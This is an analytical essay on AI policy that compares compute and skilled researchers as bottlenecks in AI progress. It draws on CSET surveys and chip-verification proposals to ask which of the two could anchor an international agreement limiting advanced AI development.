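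GPT-3 appeared the same year and took about 3,640 petaFLOPS-days to train. One petaFLOPS-day is the work a computer does in a day at a thousand trillion calculations a second. A standard laptop would have needed several thousand years to train GPT-3.

Some readers of the 2018 analysis had drawn the opposite conclusion. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses replies by Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, who both thought the growth in compute was unsustainable. Garfinkel added that if huge increases in compute had produced only the progress seen so far, people should expect less from further increases.

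### The forecast that compute would run out

Lohn and Musser tried to work out when the growth in training compute would have to stop. A petaFLOPS-day cost about $450 on rented Google AI chips, which put the cost of training GPT-3 at $1.65 million if the chips ran perfectly, though Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was more realistic. On OpenAI's trendline, a model would need just over a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million. By May 2023 a single model would cost about $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it would cost more than the annual GDP of the United States.

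Cheaper chips would barely have changed this. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027, because demand was doubling every 3.4 months. The supply of chips was also limited. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centers received about 35 million AI chips a year. If the trend had continued, training one model by the end of 2025 would have required every chip in every data center for three years.

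Their remaining argument is directly about expertise. The largest models no longer fit on one chip, so engineers have to divide them among many. Megatron-Turing, a language model that Nvidia and Microsoft announced in October 2021, ran on 4,480 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most developers use for AI. The team ran eight copies at once, each spread over 280 GPUs. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and Lohn and Musser thought that managing this communication was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. A laboratory that buys ten times as many chips also needs people who know how to make them work together.

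They concluded that future progress would depend far more on developing and attracting talent than on outspending competitors. They recommended more AI education and more H-1B visas for AI researchers.

The forecast was right about the trendline. GPT-3 had already fallen below it, and the gap widened. The research institute Epoch AI later estimated that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 240,000 petaFLOPS-days, compared with roughly 20 million on the trendline by then. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also found that the compute used for the largest models grew more slowly in the early 2020s than in the 2010s.

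Growth slowed but was still very fast. CNAS's *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) estimated that training compute grew 350 million-fold over 13 years. That is a doubling every five and a half months, or more than fourfold growth a year. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 implies about the same rate. CNAS (2024) also projected that "effective compute", which includes gains from better algorithms, could reach about a million times GPT-4's level within the expected limits on cost and hardware.

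So the forecast was much more accurate about compute growth than about what would replace it. Developers could combine spending on compute with ingenuity, and the largest companies paid for both. The emphasis on ingenuity had some support. CSET later estimated that even a billion-dollar version of one model would pass only about 80 percent of a test, while people using existing models more inventively had already done better. But that does not show that those people were hard to replace.

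### Shortages in some AI jobs and not others

In 2019 Zwetsloot and colleagues reported a "significant talent shortage in AI", both in the United States and worldwide. Gehlhaus and Mutis, also at CSET, checked this against employment and wages in *The U.S. AI Workforce* (2021). They defined the AI workforce as everyone with the skills to help design, develop or deploy AI, along with nontechnical members of the team. By this definition, it included about 14 million people in 2019, or 9 percent of American employment.

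CSET's second study looked for signs that employers wanted more workers than they could find. *The reality of America's AI talent shortages*, an article by Diana Gehlhaus in The Hill, explains that if wages and employment both rise steeply in a job that takes years of training to enter, demand has probably outrun supply. Only one of the five occupations the team examined closely fitted this pattern.

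| Occupation | What CSET found for 2015 to 2019 |
|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | Very strong growth in jobs and pay, so probably a shortage |
| Software developers | High demand, but universities were responding to it |
| Mathematicians, statisticians and data scientists | High demand, but universities were responding to it |
| User experience designers | No sign of a notable gap |
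| Project management specialists | No sign of a notable gap |

Computer science and engineering were the fastest-growing undergraduate majors between 2015 and 2018 and added more than 200,000 graduates. This growth increases the supply of software developers, but it does much less to increase the supply of research scientists, who usually need a doctorate. *U.S. AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Koslosky and colleagues, 2021) therefore made increasing the number of American AI doctorates the first goal of its policy proposals.

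Tech Brew (2021) reported that CSET had found little evidence of a massive, urgent skills gap, and that any shortage was probably confined to specialized roles such as research scientists. CSET did not claim to have proved even that shortage. The federal category of research scientists also includes people in other areas of computing, so the figures do not isolate AI. Gehlhaus also pointed out that some employers create their own shortages by paying below the market rate or hiring badly.

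The "AI talent shortage" discussed in the policy debate was therefore probably real for researchers, but not for the AI workforce as a whole. Proposals that cited it to justify training millions of people in AI addressed a different problem from the one the wage data showed.

CSET has since narrowed its definition. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) trained a classifier to pick out job advertisements for people who build AI systems rather than use them. They estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States did such work in March 2026, whereas the old definition would have given nearly 28 million. To get from advertisements to workers, they assumed that if half of the advertisements for an occupation involve building AI, so do half of the existing jobs. Nobody has tested this directly for AI. The estimate also includes data engineers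 and many managers, so it is still far larger than the number of elite researchers.

### What 400 researchers told CSET

Wages can show that employers are competing for researchers, but not whether a project stalls for lack of people or chips. CSET asked researchers that question in 2022 and published the answers in April 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*, with Musser as lead author and Lohn as a co-author. Two team members told AIhub in *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024) that the team had expected respondents to put compute above everything else.

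The conference paper *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) explains how the team selected people for the same survey. They collected the email addresses of 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Because company researchers publish less, they added 3,894 people from LinkedIn who worked as AI or machine learning engineers, or in technical jobs at 46 AI startups. Most of the responses came in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

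The survey team received 410 complete replies and 123 partial ones, a response rate of about 1.7 percent if it wrote to all 31,066 addresses. With so few replies, the people who answered could easily differ from those who didn't. Researchers short of compute may have been more willing to fill in a survey about compute, while staff at secretive companies may have ignored it. The team also gathered 47 replies through its own networks and left them out of the main analysis. Adding them did not change the core results, according to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, but that doesn't show how people who didn't reply would have answered.

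The survey asked each respondent about the project that had contributed most to their field in the previous five years. Ninety percent rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. This is the most quoted result but probably the least informative, because few people would say that their best work needed little skill, and because an input can be essential without being scarce.

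A question about money is more useful because it made respondents choose between inputs. If their current project's budget doubled, 52 percent said they would first hire more people, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. But "people" combines researchers with programmers and engineers, whom universities were producing in growing numbers. The answers also depend on what respondents already had. A professor whose university has paid for a GPU cluster may sensibly spend new money on a doctoral student.

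The team also asked researchers what had forced them to change their plans over the previous two years. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. They had revised projects about equally often for lack of researchers and lack of compute. Compute shortages were still common, since 76 percent had revised a project at least sometimes because of one, but 43 percent had never rejected a project for that reason.

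Opinions about the whole field were less favorable to talent than opinions about respondents' own projects.

| Factor | Strongly agree it drove AI progress in the past decade | Strongly agree it will in the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

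Only the changes for compute and algorithms were statistically significant. Researchers write the algorithms, so this result partly supports the importance of talent. But a few exceptional people might supply those algorithms, and respondents did not expect much from adding researchers. Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, a law firm's summary of the survey, quotes CSET's warning that the answers may reflect what researchers enjoy. Many find it dull to improve a system by giving it more chips, even though this has often worked better than more ingenious methods.

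### Academics, companies and heavy users

Of those who completed the survey, 274 (two thirds) worked at universities and 120 worked in industry. Academics reported spending much less than industry respondents on compute for their most demanding project, but their GPU-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran) were not significantly different.

This is a weaker sign of equality than it sounds, because an hour on an old GPU gets much less done than an hour on a new one, and the survey didn't record which kind people had. Academics were more likely to say their needs had grown faster than their access, but they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would limit their future work. According to Gilbert + Tobin, when academics were asked what might make them leave for industry, 35 percent called better computing resources an important factor and 70 percent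 named pay.

Gelles and Kinoshita told AIhub that academics with little compute had chosen subjects that didn't require much of it. One respondent described doing this and said such work could fill several lifetimes. That explains the lack of worry, but the survey may understate how much compute limits the field, because a professor who has never considered training a large language model won't report having abandoned such a project.

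People who used more compute were more worried about getting enough of it, more likely to have changed their plans for lack of it, and more likely to believe it would drive progress over the next decade. Academics with the highest use were the most worried. Self-selection may explain some of this, as people who believe in large models choose to work on them. The finding that talent mattered more than compute was still weakest among the people whose work most resembled that of the leading laboratories.

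### Too few people from the frontier

Even among the survey's heavy users, most used far less compute than frontier projects did. So few respondents reported very high use that Gelles and colleagues combined everyone above 50,000 GPU-hours into one group. The 4,480 GPUs used for Megatron-Turing would reach that total in about 11 hours. Lohn and Musser had expected a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 to need 7,600 GPUs for a year, or about 67 million GPU-hours.

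Of the 120 industry respondents, 84 worked at companies with more than 500 employees, but such a company could be a car manufacturer as easily as Google. Perhaps a few hundred people in the world were then designing and training the largest models. A random sample of 31,000 addresses with a 1.7 percent response rate would have drawn responses from only a handful of them, even if all had been on the list.

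Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that compute was holding back progress toward more general models, but argue that this affected a small minority of AI researchers and that talent was the greater constraint for most. Musser defended this emphasis on talent in *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, published in The Hill. He wrote that charts of rapidly growing compute use draw on a database of "notable" models, and that about three quarters of the 25 newest entries with compute figures were language models, although far fewer than three quarters of AI researchers worked on language.

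His argument works well for the survey's original purpose, advising on how the American government should support AI research. If most researchers need colleagues and data more than chips, a national computing center will disappoint many of them. CSET concluded that compute was not an "all-purpose lever" for promoting AI progress.

But someone who wants to restrain the most capable AI systems cares much more about the minority. A shortage of people in robotics laboratories is weak evidence of what would slow down OpenAI or Google. The survey also covered only the United States, so it provides no evidence of what limited researchers in China, which became subject to American export controls on chips a few months later. It supports the claim that talent was scarcer than compute for the typical American researcher in 2022, but it doesn't settle whether the same was true for elite researchers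 at the leading companies.

### AI systems that do research

By 2026, AI could supply some research labor, but all of this evidence is based on the assumption that only people can. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* calls the use of AI to speed up AI research an especially consequential development to watch, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on it.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it has a commercial interest in showing how much they can do.

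If the estimate is right, it greatly affects how scarce researchers are. Suppose the 26 percent of work that Claude leads had previously taken 26 percent of the staff's time and now took none. The same people could then do 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times, as much work. That would be equivalent to hiring a third more researchers in six months. The real gain is probably smaller, since supervision takes time and Claude may be leading the easier work.

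In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues reported a less favourable result. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished NeurIPS papers and compared the agents' output with the original researchers' work. The agents did all the engineering on their own, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. A check on one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result.

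Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question. The study also tested open-ended research, while much of the daily work at an AI company is running experiments that a person has already specified. Claude could therefore lead a quarter of that work and still fail to write a paper that the study's judges would accept.

Together, the results suggest that AI is relieving the shortage of engineers faster than the shortage of people with good research judgment. The 52 percent of CSET's respondents who put hiring first include both those who chose researchers and those who chose programmers or engineers. A laboratory that lacks programmers can now make up some of the difference by buying more compute to run more agents. It would still need people to choose the questions and notice wrong answers, and if each of them directs dozens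 of agents, losing one would set the laboratory back more than it did in 2022.

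## Why researchers could not anchor an international agreement

The researchers who answered CSET's 2022 survey may have been right that skilled people were scarcer than compute. But under a treaty that limited people, each government would still have needed a way to check that the others were complying. Fissile material suits that purpose because it is necessary, scarce, excludable, detectable, countable and without substitutes. Researchers are necessary and, at the top of the field, scarce, but they meet the other four criteria much less well.

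### The six tests applied to people

Skilled researchers pass the test of necessity because nobody has yet built an advanced AI system without them, although companies report that AI now does some of their research.

Elite researchers were also scarce, but universities can train more. Zwetsloot and colleagues reported in 2019 that the number of American bachelor's degrees in computer science and computer engineering had nearly tripled between 2009 and 2017, while the number of computer science PhD students had hardly changed over roughly the same period. Far more people wanted to study, but universities had too few teachers, and companies were hiring many of them away. A country could therefore produce more researchers by paying for more professors, though this would take years. China planned to set up 50 new AI institutions by 2020. A treaty that capped the number of researchers would have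 to cap teaching as well, because new graduates would otherwise keep raising the number.

Researchers are only partly excludable. A company that hires a researcher full time keeps her from its competitors. The same is true of chips, since two developers can't use the same computing power at the same time, as Sastry and colleagues point out. But a researcher also teaches, publishes and talks to people, and nobody can take back what others have learned from her. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. China's exit bans and the American directive of June 2026 show that governments can restrict researchers within their reach, but neither removes ideas that have already spread.

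Elite AI researchers are fairly easy to find, since most have published, but outsiders can't easily tell what they are working on. Predicting which advertisement a person will click on may use much the same mathematics as identifying vehicles in drone video, and a researcher could switch from one to the other without changing her desk, computer or job title. By contrast, if an enrichment plant switched from reactor fuel to weapons-grade uranium, inspectors could detect the change by testing a sample.

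Researchers' weakest point as a basis for an agreement is that their talent is hard to count. A head count treats a brilliant researcher and a mediocre one alike, so the parties would need some measure of ability. They could use the h-index, the largest number h for which a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Sastry and colleagues note that such measures vary between fields and favor older researchers. The h-index also ignores unpublished work, so someone who designs models at a secretive company and publishes nothing would have an h-index of zero.

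Developers can also make up for having fewer researchers. Software such as TensorFlow let teams hire less specialized engineers, and published methods save newcomers from inventing their own. Computing power can replace some of researchers' insight too. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued that simple methods using more computing power had repeatedly outperformed researchers' attempts to build their own knowledge into AI systems. If he is right, a state that accepted a cap on researchers could recover part of the loss by buying chips. A cap on chips has a similar weakness, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same hardware.

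### Who compared people with compute, and when

Before 2023, writers mostly compared talent with compute in passing, and usually for purposes other than a treaty. Heim's *Compute governance and conclusions* (October 2021), the third part of his series *Transformative AI and Compute*, was about compute and mentioned talent only as a contrast. He suggested that compute might be easier to govern than talent, ideas or data. Drawing on a list of research ideas by Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier, he pointed out that computing hardware takes up physical space and that a few cloud companies dominate the business. He also thought compute was uniquely easy to quantify compared with data and new algorithms.

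Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (August 2022), by Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua, argued that competition regulators might find it easier to detect and correct abuses involving compute than those involving talent or data. Talent is difficult to measure, compare between companies, or transfer. A competition authority can order a company to sell a data center, but if it ordered the company to hand over a research team, the researchers could resign.

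Belfield and Hua listed talent with compute and data as one of the main bottlenecks in AI. They were writing about market power, which regulators investigate under domestic or European law, with the power to demand documents. Inspectors in a rival country would have much less power, so measurement would be a bigger problem for a treaty than for an antitrust case.

The more detailed work came after the American chip controls of October 2022 and the release of ChatGPT that November, so it is hindsight. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (March 2023), Shavit worked out how governments might verify limits on training large AI models. He compared chip inspections with nuclear inspections, not with monitoring researchers. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues compared compute with talent directly, rating four inputs on four properties.

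| Input | Easy to detect | Easy to withhold | Easy to quantify | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

If high counts as three points, medium as two and low as one, the ratings total 12 for compute, 7 for talent, and 6 each for data and algorithms. Adding up ratings is crude, and Sastry and colleagues were arguing for compute, so they had some reason to stress its advantages. Still, elite researchers seem to have been a reasonable second choice by these ratings.

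Talent's only low rating is for quantifiability, which matters much more for a treaty than for other purposes. Rival governments that have agreed to a limit need a number they both accept, whereas an intelligence agency can judge which foreign companies are doing well in AI from a rough idea of who works where.

### A worked example of monitoring

The size of the problem is easier to see with numbers. These are illustrative, apart from the lengths of the two lists. Suppose an agreement bans a certain kind of AI project, and inspectors have the names of 22,000 researchers, the number Element AI found in 2018. A hundred of them secretly join a banned project. The inspectors review everyone's employer, travel and publications, and this check flags 95 percent of the people in the project. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Then:

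true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.05 × 21,900 = 1,095

share of alarms that are real = 95 ÷ (95 + 1,095) ≈ 8 percent

If the inspectors checked the 300,000 people in Tencent's estimate, the same check would produce 14,995 false alarms, and only 0.6 percent of alarms would be real. No one has a check this accurate, so the actual results would probably be worse.

The inspectors could run a second check on everyone they had flagged. If it were just as accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about 90 true alarms and 55 false ones would remain, so 62 percent would be real. For the longer list, the share would be 11 percent. But the two checks' mistakes would probably be related. A researcher who has stopped publishing and joined a secretive startup looks suspicious on paper, and in an interview she may refuse to discuss her work because of a nondisclosure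 agreement.

Inspectors can check a declared amount of plutonium more easily than they can check what a researcher is working on. If a scale gives an odd reading, an inspector can weigh the can again or send a sample to another laboratory. Measurement errors still matter, because a plant that processed 800 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 percent would have an uncertainty of 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. But inspectors can estimate that uncertainty in advance, and the state can repeat the measurement if it disputes the result. Neither side can do that with a judgment that a particular researcher is probably working on something banned.

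The comparison is fair only for plutonium that a state has declared. A hidden store can escape inspectors just as a secret research team can. Finding the store takes intelligence work, environmental samples and some luck, and inspectors cannot weigh the plutonium until someone finds it.

### What monitoring would cost researchers and states

Some of the 1,095 innocent people flagged might lose a job or the freedom to travel while inspectors investigated. If the inspectors repeated the check every year for ten years and its mistakes were random, about 40 percent of innocent researchers would come under suspicion at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

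Sastry and colleagues write that privacy and freedom of association and thought "rightly" limit what governments can do about talent. They allow for exceptions, such as funding research and granting or refusing visas, but acknowledge that some of these are contentious. Any limit on researchers restricts individuals directly. Shavit's proposal for chips avoids much of this problem by covering specialized chips in data centers and excluding personal computers, because he thinks it would be unethical to police how citizens use them.

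A check for foreign contacts would probably produce more false alarms about immigrants and people with family abroad than about others. Zwetsloot and colleagues warned in 2019 that measures against technology transfer could be discriminatory, or look that way, and that visa restrictions on whole national groups should be a last resort. They were advising the American government, but international inspectors would face the same problem, and the state with the most citizens under suspicion would probably accuse them of bias.

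States would also have little reason to declare their researchers honestly. By Zwetsloot and colleagues' count, about 20 countries had adopted national AI strategies in the two years before their report, and several had committed more than $1 billion to AI talent and research. Rivals could use a list of a country's best researchers to decide whom to recruit or spy on. Declared plutonium may also attract thieves, but researchers could be persuaded to take better-paid jobs abroad. A government that had to report how many researchers it had could also lower the number by classifying some as software engineers.

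Countries outside the agreement would benefit from any cap on researchers. In early 2017, when the White House was considering changes to the H-1B visa, Canadian technology executives drafted a letter asking their government for an immediate visa for people displaced by an American executive order. If the United States and China agreed to employ fewer elite researchers, Canada and others would have reason to make similar offers. A cap on chips would tempt outsiders to buy more chips too, but the parties could ask a handful of suppliers not to sell to them.

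The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced states' reluctance by letting them keep using their declared material for peaceful purposes. An AI agreement could similarly let researchers work on anything that was not banned. But inspectors would then need to check what the researchers were working on, which they could not learn from a list of names.

### Why chips did better

Advanced chips are much harder to produce than researchers. According to Verfassungsblog, a factory for them cost around $10 billion and took several years to set up. In 2020, Taiwan's TSMC made about 90 percent of the most advanced chips produced for outside customers, and only ASML made the machines that print them. Nuclear suppliers are less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the nuclear supplier states' lists.

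Large numbers of chips are also easy to notice. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. But unlike uranium, chips aren't radioactive, so customs officers can't find them with a radiation detector.

Chips, like researchers, can serve either beneficial or harmful projects. Shavit points out that a company training a model for a beneficial purpose may use exactly the same hardware as a criminal, so an inspector who only looks at a data center can't tell which of them owns it. He proposes building software into each chip that would save a fingerprint of the model's weights at random times. The developer would keep a history of every training run, including the data it used, and a registry would show who owned each chip. Inspectors would then examine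 a random sample of chips and check whether the fingerprints matched the histories.

Shavit estimated how many inspectors this would take. He assumed there were ten million relevant chips in the world, each three times as fast as an H100, and that someone used about 10²⁵ operations over 30 days to train a banned model. That would take only about 1,300 chips. A few of them would happen to have saved no fingerprint, so the probability that a randomly chosen chip exposes the project is roughly 0.00012. If inspectors examine 19,000 chips in those 30 days, the probability that at least one does so is

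1 − (1 − 0.00012)¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

This comes to about 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, examining them all would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The same calculation gives more favorable numbers for researchers. If 100 of 22,000 researchers are working on a banned project, about 500 randomly chosen interviews would give inspectors a 90 percent chance of meeting at least one of them. Even with 300,000 names, they would need only about 7,000 interviews. Inspectors could manage that many, but they could not rely on the answers, because a researcher can lie and her government may have told her to. A chip's owner can tamper with it, but Shavit expects most such attacks to leave physical damage that an inspector could find.

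Some of this advantage is still theoretical. Shavit had no proven method for showing that a developer's training history was genuine, and left the problem to later research. Data centers also use these chips for other work, such as climate modeling. Shavit thought some chips would have to be exempt from monitoring until someone could reliably distinguish such work from AI training.

American officials had chosen chips before anyone published this design. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan recalls arriving at the White House in 2021 with a small group, including Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins, who were convinced that compute was central to AI. Their confidence came largely from the 2020 scaling laws paper and GPT-3, though Buchanan admits they couldn't prove their case at the time. Jake Sullivan, the national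 security adviser, supported them while most of the government was occupied with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. They spent 2021 and 2022 putting the export controls in place.

Buchanan describes the policy as a way to gain a lead over China. His account explains why the argument for chips prevailed inside the American government, but it doesn't show that his group considered and rejected an international limit on researchers.

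### How chip controls leak

Chip controls have also worked less well than the six tests might suggest. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan, noted that exports of chipmaking equipment had doubled after the controls began, and that the Commerce Department could put one factory on its list and leave out another across the street. Buchanan wished the government had restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, much earlier. He thought the best argument against the controls was that the government couldn't enforce them, though he never heard anyone make it at the time. He rejected that argument but agreed that the bureau responsible was chronically short of money.

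An international agreement would also have gaps. By 2023 companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features Shavit's system needs, and governments might not be able to find them all. Once someone has trained a banned model, anyone with a copy can run it on ordinary graphics cards. Sastry and colleagues add that better chips and algorithms will gradually let developers build dangerous systems with hardware too modest to regulate. They see compute controls mainly as a way to gain time to prepare.

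Chip controls have serious weaknesses, but researchers would not be a better basis for an agreement. Even if a shipment of chips disappears, the manufacturer still has records of how many it made and who bought them. Nobody keeps a similar record of how many people learn to train language models each year.

### What people can add to verification

Researchers can still help inspectors in other ways. Sastry and colleagues argue that talent can be a means of governing AI even if it isn't the best target, because researchers can refuse to work on a project. They cite a 2019 survey in which many AI researchers said they would probably protest if an employer asked them to do work they objected to. Such researchers may also be willing to give inspectors information.

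In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs and a detailed description of the plant to the *Sunday Times*. He was not an elite scientist, so a list of leading physicists would not have included him. Inspectors can use informants without a complete list of researchers, as long as people inside a project know how to reach the inspectors and trust that they will be safe afterward. After Vanunu's disclosure, however, Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

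Large projects are more exposed to this than small ones. Suppose each member of a secret team has a 1 percent chance of informing in a given year, independently of the others. For a team of 100, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

and for a team of 500 it is over 99 percent. A careful government would choose people it trusted and watch them closely. If that reduced the chance to 0.1 percent each, a team of 100 would have only about a 10 percent chance of exposure per year.

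Interviews have a more mixed record. United Nations inspectors questioned many Iraqi scientists after the 1991 Gulf War and learned a good deal from them. But Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's work on centrifuges, kept centrifuge plans and parts buried in his garden for twelve years. He recounts in *The Bomb in My Garden* (2004) that he handed them over only after the American invasion in 2003, when he no longer had to fear Saddam Hussein's government. Interviews are much more useful if scientists and their families can leave the country afterward.

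Hiring patterns could also reveal a project. In the worked example, the 1,095 false alarms would be scattered across many employers and cities. If most of the 95 real ones came from people who had recently moved to the same town, inspectors could investigate the town without judging each person separately. A sudden stop in publishing can also be a clue, as it was for Soviet physicists when American scientists stopped publishing during the Second World War. Silence is a weaker clue for AI because companies have become more secretive for commercial reasons. Sastry and colleagues note that OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-2 in 2019.

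Evidence about people would be most useful alongside evidence about hardware. A new data center in a remote place might belong to an ordinary cloud business. But if fifty specialists in training large models had also moved there and stopped answering their old colleagues' messages, inspectors would have a much better reason to request a visit.

### The 2025 draft treaty

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that believes superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty that uses both kinds of evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. By Shavit's figures, GPT-3 would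 be in the monitored range, while PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, would be at about two and a half times the limit. Groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in facilities that inspectors could monitor.

This plan relies mainly on limiting chips, but Scher and colleagues did not think that would be enough. If researchers found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, a developer could stay below the limit and still build something the treaty was meant to prevent. The draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer, which could include more efficient training methods, and research that makes the agreement harder to verify, which could include ways to train models across many small, scattered computers.

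Under the draft, researchers working on banned subjects would have to stop, and governments would set penalties for continuing. Anyone who made a forbidden discovery by accident would have a secure way to report it. International inspectors could interview people who had worked on banned subjects or were working in neighboring fields, and track where they lived and who employed them. They could also station auditors at organizations they considered high-risk.

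Barnard and colleagues considered similar surveillance in 1946 and treated the need for it as a reason not to rely on inspections. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids some of the problems Barnard's group saw. It sets no national quota for researchers, so the parties would not have to agree on who counts as elite, and a country could not break the treaty merely by training more students. Inspectors would start with people who had worked on banned subjects, probably a much shorter list than Tencent's 300,000, so a given check would produce fewer false alarms.

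It would still be difficult to say which research was banned. A researcher trying to make a medical model run on a hospital's own computers may invent a method that makes every language model cheaper to train. She might not realize this, and an inspector who interviewed her might not either. People in neighboring fields would have to accept monitoring of legal work, and some would presumably move to countries outside the agreement.

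Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that advances in AI could make it less effective. The research ban is also weakest where it is most needed, against teams looking for ways to manage with far fewer chips. Such a team could do much of its work on a small cluster and might need to hide only its notes, while a team secretly building a huge model would have to hide thousands of chips.
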